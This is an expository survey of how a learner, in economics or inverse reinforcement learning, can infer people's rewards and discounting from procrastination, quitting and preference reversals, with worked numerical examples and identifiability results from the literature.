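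Schultheis and colleagues use "preference reversal" to mean a change toward more patience. Their simulated person spends at first and invests later, once she has survived long enough to think the risk is low, and she could have predicted this change on the first day. Fitting their model to someone who sets out for the café and ends up with donuts would give a misleading curve, because no values of a and b would make the simulated person abandon her plan. The learner would need a version in which the curve restarts at every moment, and an assumption about whether the person foresees the restarts.

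Outside the laboratory, the learner usually knows neither the rewards nor the discount function. Several combinations of the two may then fit the observed behaviour equally well, even if the learner has the right planner model and unlimited computing power. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses this ambiguity for hyperbolic discounters and short-sighted planners.

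## Learning from procrastination and abandonment in multi-step tasks

Someone working through a long task, such as writing a thesis, decides at every step whether to carry on, put the work off or give up. A learner can get more from those decisions than from a single choice of restaurant, if it can calculate what each one implies. Kleinberg and Oren found a common form for such tasks that makes the calculation easy (*Time-Inconsistent Planning*, 2014).

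They draw a task as a directed graph, in which arrows (edges) connect points (nodes). Each node is a state of progress, such as "one chapter written", and each edge is something the person can do next, at some cost. She starts at a node called s, has to reach the goal t, and can never return to a node she has left. At each node she compares every route to the goal by its perceived cost,

(cost of the next edge) + β × (total cost of the later edges),

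and takes the first edge of the route that looks cheapest. Then she compares again from the next node. She is naive, and δ is 1.

One of their graphs has three routes. With β = ½, they look like this:

| Route | Cost of each edge | True total | Seen from s | Seen from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–b–t | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| s–c–d–t | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| s–c–e–t | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

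She heads to c, planning to continue through d. At c, the route through e looks like less effort, so she takes it and ends up on the path that requires the most total effort of the three.

An observer who knows the costs can use her route to bound β. From s, the first route looks like 16 + 4β and the better route through c looks like 8 + 16β, so she goes to c only if β is below 2/3. At c she prefers e if β is below 3/4. Her route therefore implies that β is below 2/3. No naive person would complete the middle route, because she would need a β below 2/3 to reach c and above 3/4 to go on to d. Someone who completes it either made an error or plans in some other way.

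Kleinberg and Oren prove that the values of β that fit a naive person's route always form a single interval. Each option's perceived cost is linear in β, so each choice on the route has the lowest perceived cost over a single interval, and the values that fit the whole route are the overlap of these intervals. They also prove that there are never more distinct routes than edges, because each time the route changes as β rises from 0 to 1, it drops at least one edge for good. A learner that knows the costs can therefore check a short list of cases instead of a fine grid of β values.

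### What a delay reveals

The economist George Akerlof once put off posting a package for months, deciding each day to send it the next day. As Kleinberg and Oren retell it, he sent it only when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

Suppose posting the package has a disutility of 10 on any day, each day of delay adds 1, and β = ½. To her, posting it today has a disutility of 10 and waiting until tomorrow has a disutility of 1 + ½ × 10 = 6, so she waits. She faces the same comparison each day, so she keeps waiting until a deadline forces her to act. If the deadline allows 20 days of delay, her total disutility is 30, compared with 10 if she had posted the package on the first day.

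An observer who assumes consistent planning can't explain why anyone would choose a harmful delay that brings no benefit, so he would conclude that she doesn't care when the package arrives. If he knows that she is naive and that β = ½, he can conclude only that a day's delay costs her less than 5. If he knows the costs but not β, he can conclude that β is below 0.9, since she waits whenever 1 + 10β is less than 10. He learns nothing more by watching her wait for another 19 days.

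With a fixed β, she posts the package either immediately or at the last moment, but real people often finish in between. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) allows for this by drawing a new β each day. Suppose β is 1, meaning no present bias, on a third of days and ⅓ on the rest. She then posts the package on the first unbiased day, after an average wait of two days if there is no deadline. An observer who watches her do many such jobs can use the delays to estimate how often she is free of present bias.

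Indifference can produce a record similar to that of a changing β. *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) describes a reviewer with β = ½ who faces a job that costs 6 and a delay that costs 3. Because he halves future costs, doing the job today and leaving it until tomorrow both look like 6 to him, so he tosses a coin each day. Busy and quiet days could create the same pattern, so a learner would need other evidence before attributing it to a changing β.

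### What quitting reveals

To model giving up, Kleinberg and Oren place a reward r at the goal. The person collects it only after the last step, so at every decision she values it at βr. She quits when the perceived effort of every remaining route exceeds βr.

Suppose a task has two steps that take 2 and then 6 units of effort, followed by a reward r. A person with β = ½, who gives future effort and rewards half weight, takes the first step and quits before the second. When she started, the task seemed to take 2 + ½ × 6 = 5 units of effort. This was no more than ½r, so r must be at least 10. When she quit, the second step seemed to take 6, which was more than ½r, so r must be below 12. The whole task takes 8, so by her own undiscounted standards, the reward was worth between 2 and 4 more than the effort of the whole task.

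An observer who assumes that quitting was her best choice concludes that the reward r is below 6. He must then treat her first step as a mistake, because a task that costs 8 isn't worth starting for a reward of less than 6.

He could have reached the right conclusion without knowing β. In general, r is at least 6 + 2/β because she started, and below 6/β because she quit:

| β | Lowest possible r | r must be below |
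|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 20 |

The two limits are compatible only if β is below 2/3, in which case r is above 9. A naive person with δ = 1 never starts a task that isn't worth finishing, because she gives the first cost its full weight and discounts the reward. So the observer can infer from her starting that she valued the goal enough to make the task worth finishing, and from her quitting that she is present-biased.

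This reasoning assumes that she knew the costs from the beginning. If a person with no bias and an r of 5.5 expected the second step to cost 3, then discovered it cost 6, she would also start and quit, and both decisions would be right.

Small differences in β can also look like large differences in value. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) describes two runners who train for two weeks for a race that each values at 27. On the same scale, an easy workout takes 1 unit of effort in either week, while a hard one takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race then takes 13 after two easy workouts, 1 after two hard ones, and 16 after one of each.

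A runner with β = 0.49 slightly prefers two easy workouts to two hard ones (a perceived effort of 7.86 against 7.90), sticks to that plan and finishes the race. A runner with β = 0.51 slightly prefers two hard workouts (8.10 against 8.14). She does the first, switches to the easy workout in the second week, and gives up when the perceived effort of the race is 16 and the perceived reward is 13.77. An observer who ignored present bias would probably conclude that the second runner cared less about the race, although she values it just as much as the first runner and is less biased.

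Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, point out that a sophisticated person never quits halfway, so unprompted quitting is evidence of at least some naivety. But it is harder to infer a sophisticated person's values from a refusal to start. In one of their examples, a first stage costs 3. The second stage costs 3 if she does it straight away, or 5 if she puts it off. With β = ½:

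| Reward | What she expects after the first stage | How the task looks at the start | Discounted reward | Does she start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | To do the second stage at once, for 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 10 | To put it off and pay 5 | 5.5 | 5 | No |
| 11 | To put it off and pay 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Yes |

With a reward of 9, she knows that she would never do the second stage if she put it off, so she doesn't put it off. A reward of 10 is just large enough that she would still do the second stage after postponing it, so she is tempted to postpone, and the extra effort this would take makes the whole task unattractive. If she refuses the task, the reward r could be below 9 or between 10 and 11. Kleinberg and colleagues construct tasks in which the number of such separate ranges grows exponentially with the length of the task.

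The values of β that fit a sophisticated person's route can have gaps too. In another graph, she takes the same route with β = 1 and β = 0.1, but a different one with β = ½.

### How much procrastination can cost

Several of the best-known theorems about task graphs take the costs and β as given and predict what a person will do. They show in which tasks a wrong assumption about the person's planning would lead to the worst predictions, but they don't help a learner infer how much the person values the goal.

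A naive person's total cost can be exponentially higher than the minimum, as in Sarver's example of the job whose cost almost doubled every day. Kleinberg and Oren prove that every task where this happens contains a large copy of the example's structure, which they call a fan. A fan is a long path with an exit to the goal from each node.

The proof relies on the fact that one step can raise the minimum remaining cost by a factor of at most 1/β, since otherwise she would have preferred the cheapest route. She therefore has to climb through many levels of remaining cost to reach an exponentially high one. At the last node on each level, she still has a route to the goal that stays at or below that level. Her own path only goes higher from there, so the two never meet again before the goal. These unused routes are the exits of the fan, so she can waste this much only by repeatedly passing up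 chances to finish.

A sophisticated person never pays more than 1/β times the minimum. At each node she minimises

(cost of the next edge)/β + (what she will really pay after that).

This sum is at least her true cost from that node, and at most the same sum for the first edge of the cheapest route. Working backwards from the goal, if she would pay at most 1/β times the minimum from the next node on that route, she would also pay at most 1/β times the minimum from her current node. In the package example, she would delay by k days only if 1 + ½(k − 1 + 10) is at most 10. She would therefore delay by at most nine days, for a total cost of 19, which is within the limit of 20.

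The guarantee disappears if she is even slightly too optimistic about her future bias. If she is too pessimistic, her cost is at most 1/β̂ times the minimum. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the comparison reverses when people collect rewards along the way instead of incurring costs. A naive person always gets at least a fraction β of the best total, while a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small share, a much worse result than that of the sophisticated film-goer who saw the worst of the four films.

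Procrastination can be exponentially costly even for someone who is unbiased on some days. Gravin and colleagues imagine homework whose cost doubles every night as the student forgets the lecture. If he is unbiased a third of the time and otherwise triples the cost of working today, he waits with probability 2/3 each day. His expected cost of finishing grows by a factor of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 a day. More generally, suppose a task's cost grows by a factor of B each day, and 1/β, the factor by which he inflates today's cost, exceeds B with probability P. His expected cost then grows by a factor of about B × P each day. If the largest possible value of B × P is above 1, the worst task is exponentially costly. If it is below 1, the expected cost can't exceed a fixed multiple of the minimum, however long the task lasts.

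### Why removing options can help

Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = ½ who has three weeks to do two projects. Her effort is 1 in a week when she does no project, 4 when she does one and 9 when she does both. Passing the course is worth 16 to her on the same scale.

The student skips the first week, planning to do one project in each of the other two. In the second week, she perceives the effort of doing one project now and one later as 4 + 2 = 6, and the effort of doing both in the last week as 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits again. In the last week, she perceives the effort of the two projects as 9 and the reward for passing as 8, so she drops out. If the instructor requires the first project by the end of the second week, she does one project in each remaining week and passes.

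A consistent person could never benefit from losing an option, so seeing both versions would give a learner good evidence that she is inconsistent, as long as she didn't also learn something about the work from the deadline. A learner that assumed she was consistent would infer from the first version that passing was worth less than 9 to her, and from the second that it was worth at least 9. With the right planner model, it would infer from the first version that the value was between 11 and 18, and the second would raise the lower limit to 12.

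Dividing a task into steps can change how many people finish it. Kleinberg and Oren consider a population in which β is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a task that takes 75 units of effort for a reward worth 100. When the task is a single step, 25% of people complete it. Splitting it into steps of 25 and 50 raises the figure to 50%, and the best division into four steps raises it to 71%. A learner that used completion rates to measure how many people valued the goal would get three different answers, although everyone values it equally.

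Sometimes a person completes a task only because it includes an option that she never uses. In one example, buying a violin and taking the first lessons costs 4, and learning to play is worth 20 to someone with β = ½. She can then train seriously, at an immediate cost of 11, or casually, at a cost of 4 and then 9. At the start, the serious plan seems to cost 4 + 5.5 = 9.5, which is less than her discounted reward of 10, so she begins. After the first lessons, serious training seems to cost 11 and casual training only 4 + 4.5 = 8.5, so she trains casually and finishes. If she had considered only casual training, the whole task would have seemed to cost 10.5, and she would never have bought the violin. A learner whose model left out the serious option would therefore overestimate her reward, putting it at 21 or more. Kleinberg and Oren use the violin to illustrate a graph of this shape, and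 they note that a designer could also exploit such false hopes.

Fomin and Strømme (2019) report in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* that two groups independently proved that finding the best set of options to remove is, in general, NP-complete, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. Fomin and Strømme show that finding the best single path is easy, because an algorithm can work backwards from the goal and keep only the steps the person would accept. Allowing just one point where the person has a choice makes the problem NP-complete again, though it is manageable if there are few such points and the costs are modest whole numbers.

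Adding penalties leaves more room for error than deleting options. The runner who gave up would finish if switching to the easy workout carried a fee of ½. Albers and Kraft prove that a designer who knows only a range for β can choose fees that work for everyone in that range, and that these fees need at most twice the reward required by fees tailored to a single β. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) considers a designer who also wants the person to complete particular steps along the way.

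These limits on designing tasks don't make inference any harder, because a learner that knows the graph can quickly simulate what any candidate person would do.

### A semester of delays

In real tasks the learner doesn't know how burdensome the work is for each person, and some people delay for reasons other than present bias. *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* (Zhang and Ma, 2024) studied New York University students who had to spend seven hours taking part in research during a 109-day semester. Finishing early earned no extra credit. Among 84 students, those who discounted delayed money more steeply tended to do the work later on average, but the correlation was only 0.28. The correlation with the day they finished was 0.21, which was not statistically significant. Most of the variation in when students worked must have had other sources.

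In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) looked for those sources in records of 173 students from the same course. They sorted the students into eight patterns, including early finishers, steady workers and people who left nearly everything until the end. They then simulated students who decided each week how many half-hour units to attempt, given the effort involved, the appeal of free time and their chance of completing each unit. They compared the shapes of the simulated and real curves, but did not fit the models to individual students.

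Three explanations could each produce the last-minute pattern:

| Explanation | What the simulated student does | What should reduce the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Steady discounting, with the credit felt only at the end of the semester | Plans to work late and does so | Giving the reward as soon as the work is done |
| Steeper discounting of future effort than of future reward | Plans to start in week 2, then in week 2 plans to start in week 4, and so on | A larger reward |
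| Waiting for an interesting study | Holds off until one appears or time runs short | Making every study equally dull |

The comparison ruled out none of the three explanations, and Chebolu and Dayan suggest the changes in the last column as ways to tell them apart. Each explanation implies something very different about what a student wants. The first student is following her own plan, while the second keeps failing to start when she meant to. The third may be entirely patient. In the simulations, adding discounting of 10% a week made her stop waiting and take whatever study was available, so a learner that interpreted her delay as impatience would have the effect of discounting backwards.

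Other simulated students worked steadily because effort became much more tiring when they did a lot in one week. Some finished in the middle of the semester because they underestimated how quickly they could work. The models had so many adjustable features that it isn't surprising they could reproduce most of the curves. The result is better evidence that late work is ambiguous than that any of the three explanations is true of a particular student.

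A later paper, *Now or later*, fits a model to the students' records and finds that discounting, effort and the chance of completing the work all help to explain their delays. The inferred discount factors correlate with the students' choices about money and with their own reports of impulsiveness and procrastination. These correlations are reasonable support for the discount factors, but they don't test the inferred effort costs or how much the students cared about the credit, which a learner would need to know to help them.

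Models of this kind may also leave out an important motive. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* argues that discounting can't easily explain which tasks people put off or why procrastinating often feels bad. It proposes that people avoid some work because of what their progress would reveal about their competence. If that is right, someone may put off a task because she cares a great deal about the result.

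## What choices alone leave undetermined

The students who put off their research hours left only one semester of records, but much of the ambiguity would remain even if a learner could watch the same students make the same choices forever. Economists call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Without further assumptions, neither a person's rewards nor her discount function is identifiable from her choices.

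### Any discount factor will fit

Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that some utility function exactly fits an exponential discounter's choices, whatever discount factor the analyst assumes. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Jaap Abbring, Øystein Daljord and Fedor Iskhakov, extends the result to sophisticated planners with beta-delta discounting.

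The argument works backwards from the last period. Suppose a student can study or watch television tonight, and can take an exam or skip it tomorrow. The analyst sets the rewards for television and for skipping to 0 and measures every other reward relative to them. With softmax choice and α = 1, the log odds of picking one option over another equal the difference in their values.

Tomorrow, she takes the exam 95% of the time if she has studied and 50% if she hasn't. Nothing comes after the exam, so discounting doesn't affect this choice, and the reward for taking it equals the log of the odds. This is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 if she has studied and 0 if she hasn't.

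The analyst can also calculate how much arriving prepared is worth. Economists usually treat the randomness in softmax choice as passing tastes that the person knows about but the analyst doesn't. She therefore chooses whichever option suits her on the day, and the average value of the option she chooses is −ln(probability of skipping). This is 3.00 if she has studied and 0.69 if she hasn't, so being prepared is worth 2.30.

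Tonight, she studies half the time, so studying and television are equally good to her on average. The tedium of studying must equal the discounted gain, 2.30 × βδ. If βδ is 1, the tedium is 2.30. If βδ is ½, it is 1.15, and if βδ is 0.1, it is 0.23. All three fit her behaviour perfectly, so the analyst can't tell a patient student who hates studying from an impatient one who hardly minds it. With more periods, the analyst repeats this step for each earlier one, and can always choose a value for the unknown reward that fits her choices.

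### Changing the future but not the present

To find βδ, the analyst needs a variable that changes the student's future without changing how she feels about studying tonight. Economists call the assumption that the variable doesn't affect today's reward an exclusion restriction.

Suppose in some terms a student can also win a scholarship by taking the exam, but only if she is prepared. If she has studied, she now takes the exam 99% of the time, so arriving prepared is worth 3.91 more than arriving unprepared, a difference 1.61 larger than in terms without the scholarship. If she also studies 69% of the time instead of 50%, the log-odds of studying have risen by 0.80. The analyst can conclude that βδ is 0.80/1.61, or about 0.5, and that studying has a disutility of 1.15 for her.

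The conclusion depends on the restriction. If the scholarship also made studying more stressful, adding 0.4 to its cost, the same choices would imply a βδ of 0.75. The choices alone can't show whether this happened.

Choices over two periods can identify only the product βδ, because β and δ always appear multiplied together. With three periods, rewards one period away are weighted by βδ and rewards two periods away by βδ², so comparing her responses to the two can reveal δ. Abbring and colleagues show that each exclusion restriction produces a polynomial equation in β and δ. Two restrictions usually leave a finite number of solutions, each with its own utility function. The proof requires a sophisticated planner and doesn't readily extend to partially naive ones.

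A quantity can be identifiable and still be very hard to estimate. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. They recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities. But when they drew 100 random samples of choices, the estimates were scattered along a curve on which β × δ is about 0.4, so they estimated the product fairly precisely but not the two factors. An exponential model fitted to choices from the same kind of people gave δ = 0.40, with no sign of present bias.

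This may help to explain an odd result from an earlier study of margarine purchases by Daljord, Dubé and Kong. They assumed that the price of a rival brand doesn't change how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today, though it may affect which brand the household wants to get used to. Using an exponential model, they estimated a δ of 0.41 per week. If that were literally true, households would value a pleasure ten weeks away at about 0.01% of the same pleasure today. If the shoppers were present-biased, 0.41 might be closer to βδ, with δ itself much closer to 1. The low estimate might also mean that few people think ahead when they buy margarine.

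Hanming Fang and Yang Wang published a proof in 2015 that similar restrictions identify the discount parameters of partially naive people, and applied their model to women's decisions about mammograms. Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that their main claim has no implications for whether the model is identifiable, and that the proof is incorrect and incomplete. Abbring and colleagues still think the model may be identifiable.

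They attribute the difficulty of estimating β and δ to the reliance on exclusion restrictions, which capture preference reversals only indirectly. They suggest that a person's willingness to restrict her own later options may be more informative.

### Two gym members with the same behaviour

Machine learning researchers face the same problem because, as Rawat and Rust show, their usual model gives the same softmax probabilities as the economists' model. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate instead assume that the learner already knows the discount function, and study what it can find out about the rewards.

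In their example, a person can join a gym, which has a reward of −1, or go home. If she joins, she can then exercise, which has a reward of −16 and brings a benefit of 30 one period later, or go home. Going home has a reward of 0. She weights a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + t).

At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home. A resolute planner joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins.

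Now compare her with a second person, who enjoys signing up but feels bad afterwards whether she exercises or not:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 13 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −44 |
| Reward for going home after joining | 0 | −28 |
| Reward from the later benefit | 30 | 30 |
| Joining and exercising, seen from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Joining and going home, seen from the start | −1 | −1 |
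| Exercising minus going home, once a member | −1 | −1 |
| Joining and exercising, undiscounted | 13 | −1 |

If both are naive, or both sophisticated, they make the same choices with the same probabilities, so even unlimited observation at this gym would not distinguish them. Yet without discounting, the first should join and exercise and the second should stay at home, so an assistant serving their long-run preferences would have to give them opposite advice.

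The second set of rewards comes from adding 14 to the reward for joining and subtracting 28 from everything a member can do next. Before she joins, she counts the 28 at half its value, so the two changes cancel. Once she has joined, both of her options are worse by the same amount, so her choice stays the same. Any other number could replace 14, as long as twice that number replaces 28. This is a form of potential shaping, a change to the rewards that shifts the value of every action in a state equally. For an exponential discounter, potential shaping is fairly harmless, because the best policy stays the same as long as the learner plans with the discounter's δ. It does harm here because the learner is meant to plan with different weights from the ones that produced the behaviour.

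Skalse and Abate prove that the choices of naive and sophisticated planners determine the rewards up to shaping of this kind, with one free number for each state. They also prove that this freedom can leave the best policy under another discount function undetermined. If the two functions weight the next period differently, then in almost any environment, every set of rewards has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under the first function but a different best policy under the second, exponential one. This covers removing present bias, which changes the next period's weight from βδ to δ. If the functions differ only at longer delays, as when a learner wants to correct for a two-step planning horizon, Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in some environments, but not that it arises in almost all.

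The theorems require softmax choice and tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. The learner must also know how actions lead to new states, how the person discounts and how noisy she is. In practice a learner would know less, so these conditions make its task look easier than it is. But the theorems also allow any rewards, which makes the task look harder. If the learner knew that going home is worth 0 to members as well, it could rule out the second person immediately.

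Economists make this sort of assumption when they set one option's reward to 0 in every state. This fixes the number that choices leave free in each state, which is why Abbring and colleagues find only one utility function for each pair of β and δ. They point out that choices can't test the assumption, although it affects many predictions about what people would do under a new policy.

Observing the same person in a different environment can also help. If the gym made new members wait one more period before their first session, joining and then going home would still be worth −1 to the first person at the start, but 13 − 28/3 ≈ 3.7 to the second. If both were sophisticated, only the second would join.

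### Consistent people who change their minds

When the exclusion restrictions are too weak, researchers can instead compare the choices people make in advance with those they make on the day, as Read and van Leeuwen did with snacks. Averaged over all their conditions, the share of healthy choices fell from about half in advance to about a fifth on the day. Fluctuating tastes alone could produce such a change.

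Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, describe a population that behaves this way without present bias. Each day, each person has an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit and a 20% chance of feeling so full that she prefers the healthy one by 5 units. If she doesn't know in advance how she will feel, the healthy snack is the better choice, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Suppose 38% of people don't know and 62% do. Then 38% plus a fifth of 62%, or about 50%, choose the healthy snack in advance, but only 20% choose it on the day. About 30% switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, even though everyone is time-consistent.

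A choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. If she sticks to her plan even occasionally, an analyst can always treat her as consistent by supposing that she cares a great deal on those occasions. Strack and Taubinsky prove that this holds whenever the options lie along a line and she likes them less the further they are from her favourite, as with shares of a job to do today. If the analyst knows how she ranked all the options in advance, consistency is ruled out only if she preferred one option to another in advance and then always prefers the second when the time comes. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study that has found this pattern.

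This standard may be too demanding. Suppose she keeps to her plan only once in a hundred times. Her choices are consistent only if her preference on that occasion is more than 99 times as strong as on the others. Few people would believe this about a snack. An analyst who can put a limit on how much feelings vary can reject consistency more often.

Fluctuating tastes also affect estimates of β. Suppose someone plans to divide a job equally between two dates. When the first date arrives, she does 45% of it that day on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The analyst knows that the cost of effort is the square of the amount she does. Even so, the implied β depends on what the analyst thinks she has learned since making the plan:

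| What she learns on the first date | Implied β |
|---|---|
| How hard the work is on both dates, with no link between them | 0.82 |
| How hard it is today, with no link to the later date | 0.72 |
| How hard it is on both dates, where the later difficulty is today's times a random factor | 0.93 |
| How hard it is today, where only part of any extra difficulty carries over | 0.56 |
| How hard it is today, where any extra difficulty grows by the later date | 1.53 |

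The usual estimating equation corresponds to the first row. Augenblick and colleagues used it to get a β of 0.89 for their Berkeley subjects. Without that row's assumption, Strack and Taubinsky calculate that the subjects' choices fit any β from 0.66 to 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates. Stable differences between people explain at most 2% of the variation in how those subjects revised their plans, so something that changes from week to week must explain most of it.

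One remedy is to have people price their preferences in money they will pay or receive much later. Suppose someone choosing in advance would give up $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. Her average price for the healthy snack is now 20 cents, while a consistent person's average would still be $1. Strack and Taubinsky show that such prices can identify β, as long as nothing she learns in the meantime changes how much she values the money. This assumption seems reasonable for small sums paid some time later. In a work experiment by Augenblick and Rabin, for example, β is the average payment people require for a task when asked in advance, divided by the average they require on the day.

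Discounting may also fluctuate, as it does for the time-consistent borrowers in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, by Siddharth Chatterjee and Daniel Garrett. Competing lenders still offer these borrowers contracts that give worse terms to people who spend early, which economists usually explain by present bias. That explanation implies that people borrow too much and repay too late, but in Chatterjee and Garrett's model the contracts often lead borrowers to spend too late. If borrowers predict their own patience correctly, a regulator with no better information than the lenders can't make them better off. A learner that saw only the contracts and repayments could therefore support opposite policies, depending on which model it assumed.

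### Planner and reward together

All of these results assume something about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that assumes nothing. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so a learner that knew what a person would do in every situation still couldn't rule out any reward function. Someone who joins a gym and goes home might be a flawless planner who likes wasting money, or might always do the opposite of what she wants. Favouring simple explanations doesn't help, because these strange explanations take hardly more words to describe than the behaviour itself. But few learners need to start without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is acting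 irrationally, which suggests that they share assumptions a learner could adopt. Even assuming only that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out the person who always does the opposite of what she wants. What the gym member says about her plans, or pays to avoid, can narrow the possibilities further, though the learner must assume that she means what she says.

The table shows what unlimited data of each kind would determine. Every row except the first assumes that the learner knows how noisy the person's choices are.

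| Data | Assumptions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in any number of settings | None about the planner | Nothing about the rewards |
| Choices in one setting | The planner and discount function are known | The rewards, apart from one free number per state |
| Choices in one setting | The same, and one option is worth 0 in every state | All the rewards |
| Choices over two periods as the future changes | The change doesn't affect today's reward | The product βδ |
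| Choices over three or more periods, with two such changes | The same, and the person is sophisticated | Usually a finite number of pairs of β and δ, which are hard to estimate separately |
| Choices in advance and on the day | The person's expectations are accurate | Inconsistency, but only if some preference always reverses |
| Prices in advance and on the day, in money paid much later | The value of the money doesn't change in between | β |
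| Choices between menus, or of commitments | The person has no other reason to limit her options | Whether she expects to give in to temptation |

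## What goes wrong when the assumed planner is wrong

The standard assumptions about how people plan are wrong in most applications, a point that *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes as well known. Some of these errors hardly matter, while others reverse the learner's advice.

### One record, two sets of costs

Suppose an employee can claim back her expenses every month. The form opens on Monday and closes on Friday, and the refund, worth 12 or 18 to her, arrives weeks later. Filing takes 6 units of effort on either day. She is naive, with β = ½, δ = 1 and α = 1.

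On Friday, a refund of 12 feels like 6, which equals the effort of filing, so she files half the time. A refund of 18 feels like 9, so she files 95% of the time. On Monday, she expects to file on Friday, and Friday's effort feels half as large as Monday's, so she files just 5% of claims of either size that day.

A learner sees these frequencies and knows the refunds, but not the effort or the noise. Her log odds of filing on Friday are

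α(βR − e) = αβ(R − e/β),

where R is the refund and e the effort. A consistent person with a noise setting of αβ and an effort of e/β would have the same log odds. A learner that assumes consistency can therefore fit her Friday choices perfectly, but it infers an effort of 12 and an α of ½, which makes her look more erratic than she is. To explain why she rarely files on Monday, it has to suppose that the form takes even more effort that day.

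| | Assuming a consistent planner | Assuming a naive planner, β = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on Friday | 12 | 6 |
| Effort on Monday | About 18 | 6 |
| α | 0.5 | 1 |
| Advice about a refund worth 10 | Let it lapse | File the claim |
| Claims filed if the form closes on Monday (refund of 12, refund of 18) | 5%, 50% | 50%, 95% |
| Refunds of 12 claimed if she must decide a week ahead | 50% | 95% |
| Refunds of 12 claimed on Friday if the money arrives at once | 50% | Over 99% |

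With an earlier deadline, she would file about as many claims as before, four days sooner. The first learner would recommend against the change because it wrongly predicts that she would lose refunds. Asking her to commit a week ahead would nearly double her claims for refunds of 12, but the learner would predict no benefit.

The naive model could be wrong for another employee. If she really is consistent, finds the form tiresome and has busy Mondays, following the second learner's advice would leave her 2 worse off for every refund of 10. The two women's original records are almost the same, but moving the deadline would quickly show which model is right.

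### Simulated people with known rewards

These errors are hard to measure in real people because nobody knows their true rewards, and people's own reports of them may be biased. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) instead simulated people and chose their rewards.

An ordinary simulated planner finds the value of each state with the Bellman update, which adds the best action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this rule at a time to produce eight biases. Three concerned time: a low discount factor, a planning horizon of h steps, and hyperbolic discounting. The other five were softmax noise, optimism or pessimism, misjudged control over chance, a distorted sense of gains and losses, and attention only to the most intense moment of an experience. For hyperbolic discounting, they replaced the usual sum with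 (r + V)/(1 + kV), where r is the immediate reward and V the value of the next state. They didn't simulate naive and sophisticated versions, so their results don't show how much confusing the two would harm inference.

The measure of error was log loss, which is −ln(p) when the learner assigns probability p to the true rewards. In the first test, the learner had to choose among 64 possible sets of rewards in small, randomly generated problems. Assigning equal probability to all 64 would give a log loss of 4.16.

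When the learner assumed that biased people were consistent apart from softmax noise, its log loss could be higher than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether. The wrong planner can make the learner confident in the wrong rewards, while a learner with no data remains uncertain. If the learner assigns the true rewards a probability of one in a thousand, its log loss is 6.9.

### When a bias reveals more

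The other main finding was that a learner with the correct model could often infer more from a biased person than from a perfect planner. After 30 observed steps, this was true of every bias except the distorted sense of gains and losses, when each bias was set to the strength that made inference easiest.

Suppose eating a biscuit does 8 units of harm later, and the learner must infer whether the immediate pleasure is 2 or 6. A perfect planner refuses the biscuit in both cases, because the harm outweighs the pleasure, so her refusals don't show which value is correct. Someone with β = ½ counts the later harm as only 4, so she eats the biscuit if the pleasure is 6 and refuses it if the pleasure is 2. The learner can therefore infer the value from a single choice.

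The learner doesn't need her exact β, since any value between ¼ and ¾ leads to the same conclusion. But if it put no limit on the pleasure and assumed she was consistent, it would infer from her eating the biscuit that the pleasure was above 8. It might then offer her more biscuits, although each one leaves her 2 worse off.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. The learner had to infer which of four weights a driver gave to keeping up her speed as she merged between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the learner did barely better than guessing (a log loss of 1.383, compared with 1.386). Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.69, about the same as if the learner had narrowed the four weights to two.

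The comparison somewhat overstates how informative bias is, because the perfect planner never makes a mistake. A consistent person with α = 1 would eat the biscuit 12% of the time if the pleasure were 6 and 0.2% if it were 2, so enough observations would distinguish the two. Chan and colleagues prove that softmax noise alone can make behaviour far more informative than perfect choice. In their random problems, the three most informative biases were optimism, underestimating one's control and softmax noise, none of which concerns time.

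### Help that makes someone worse off

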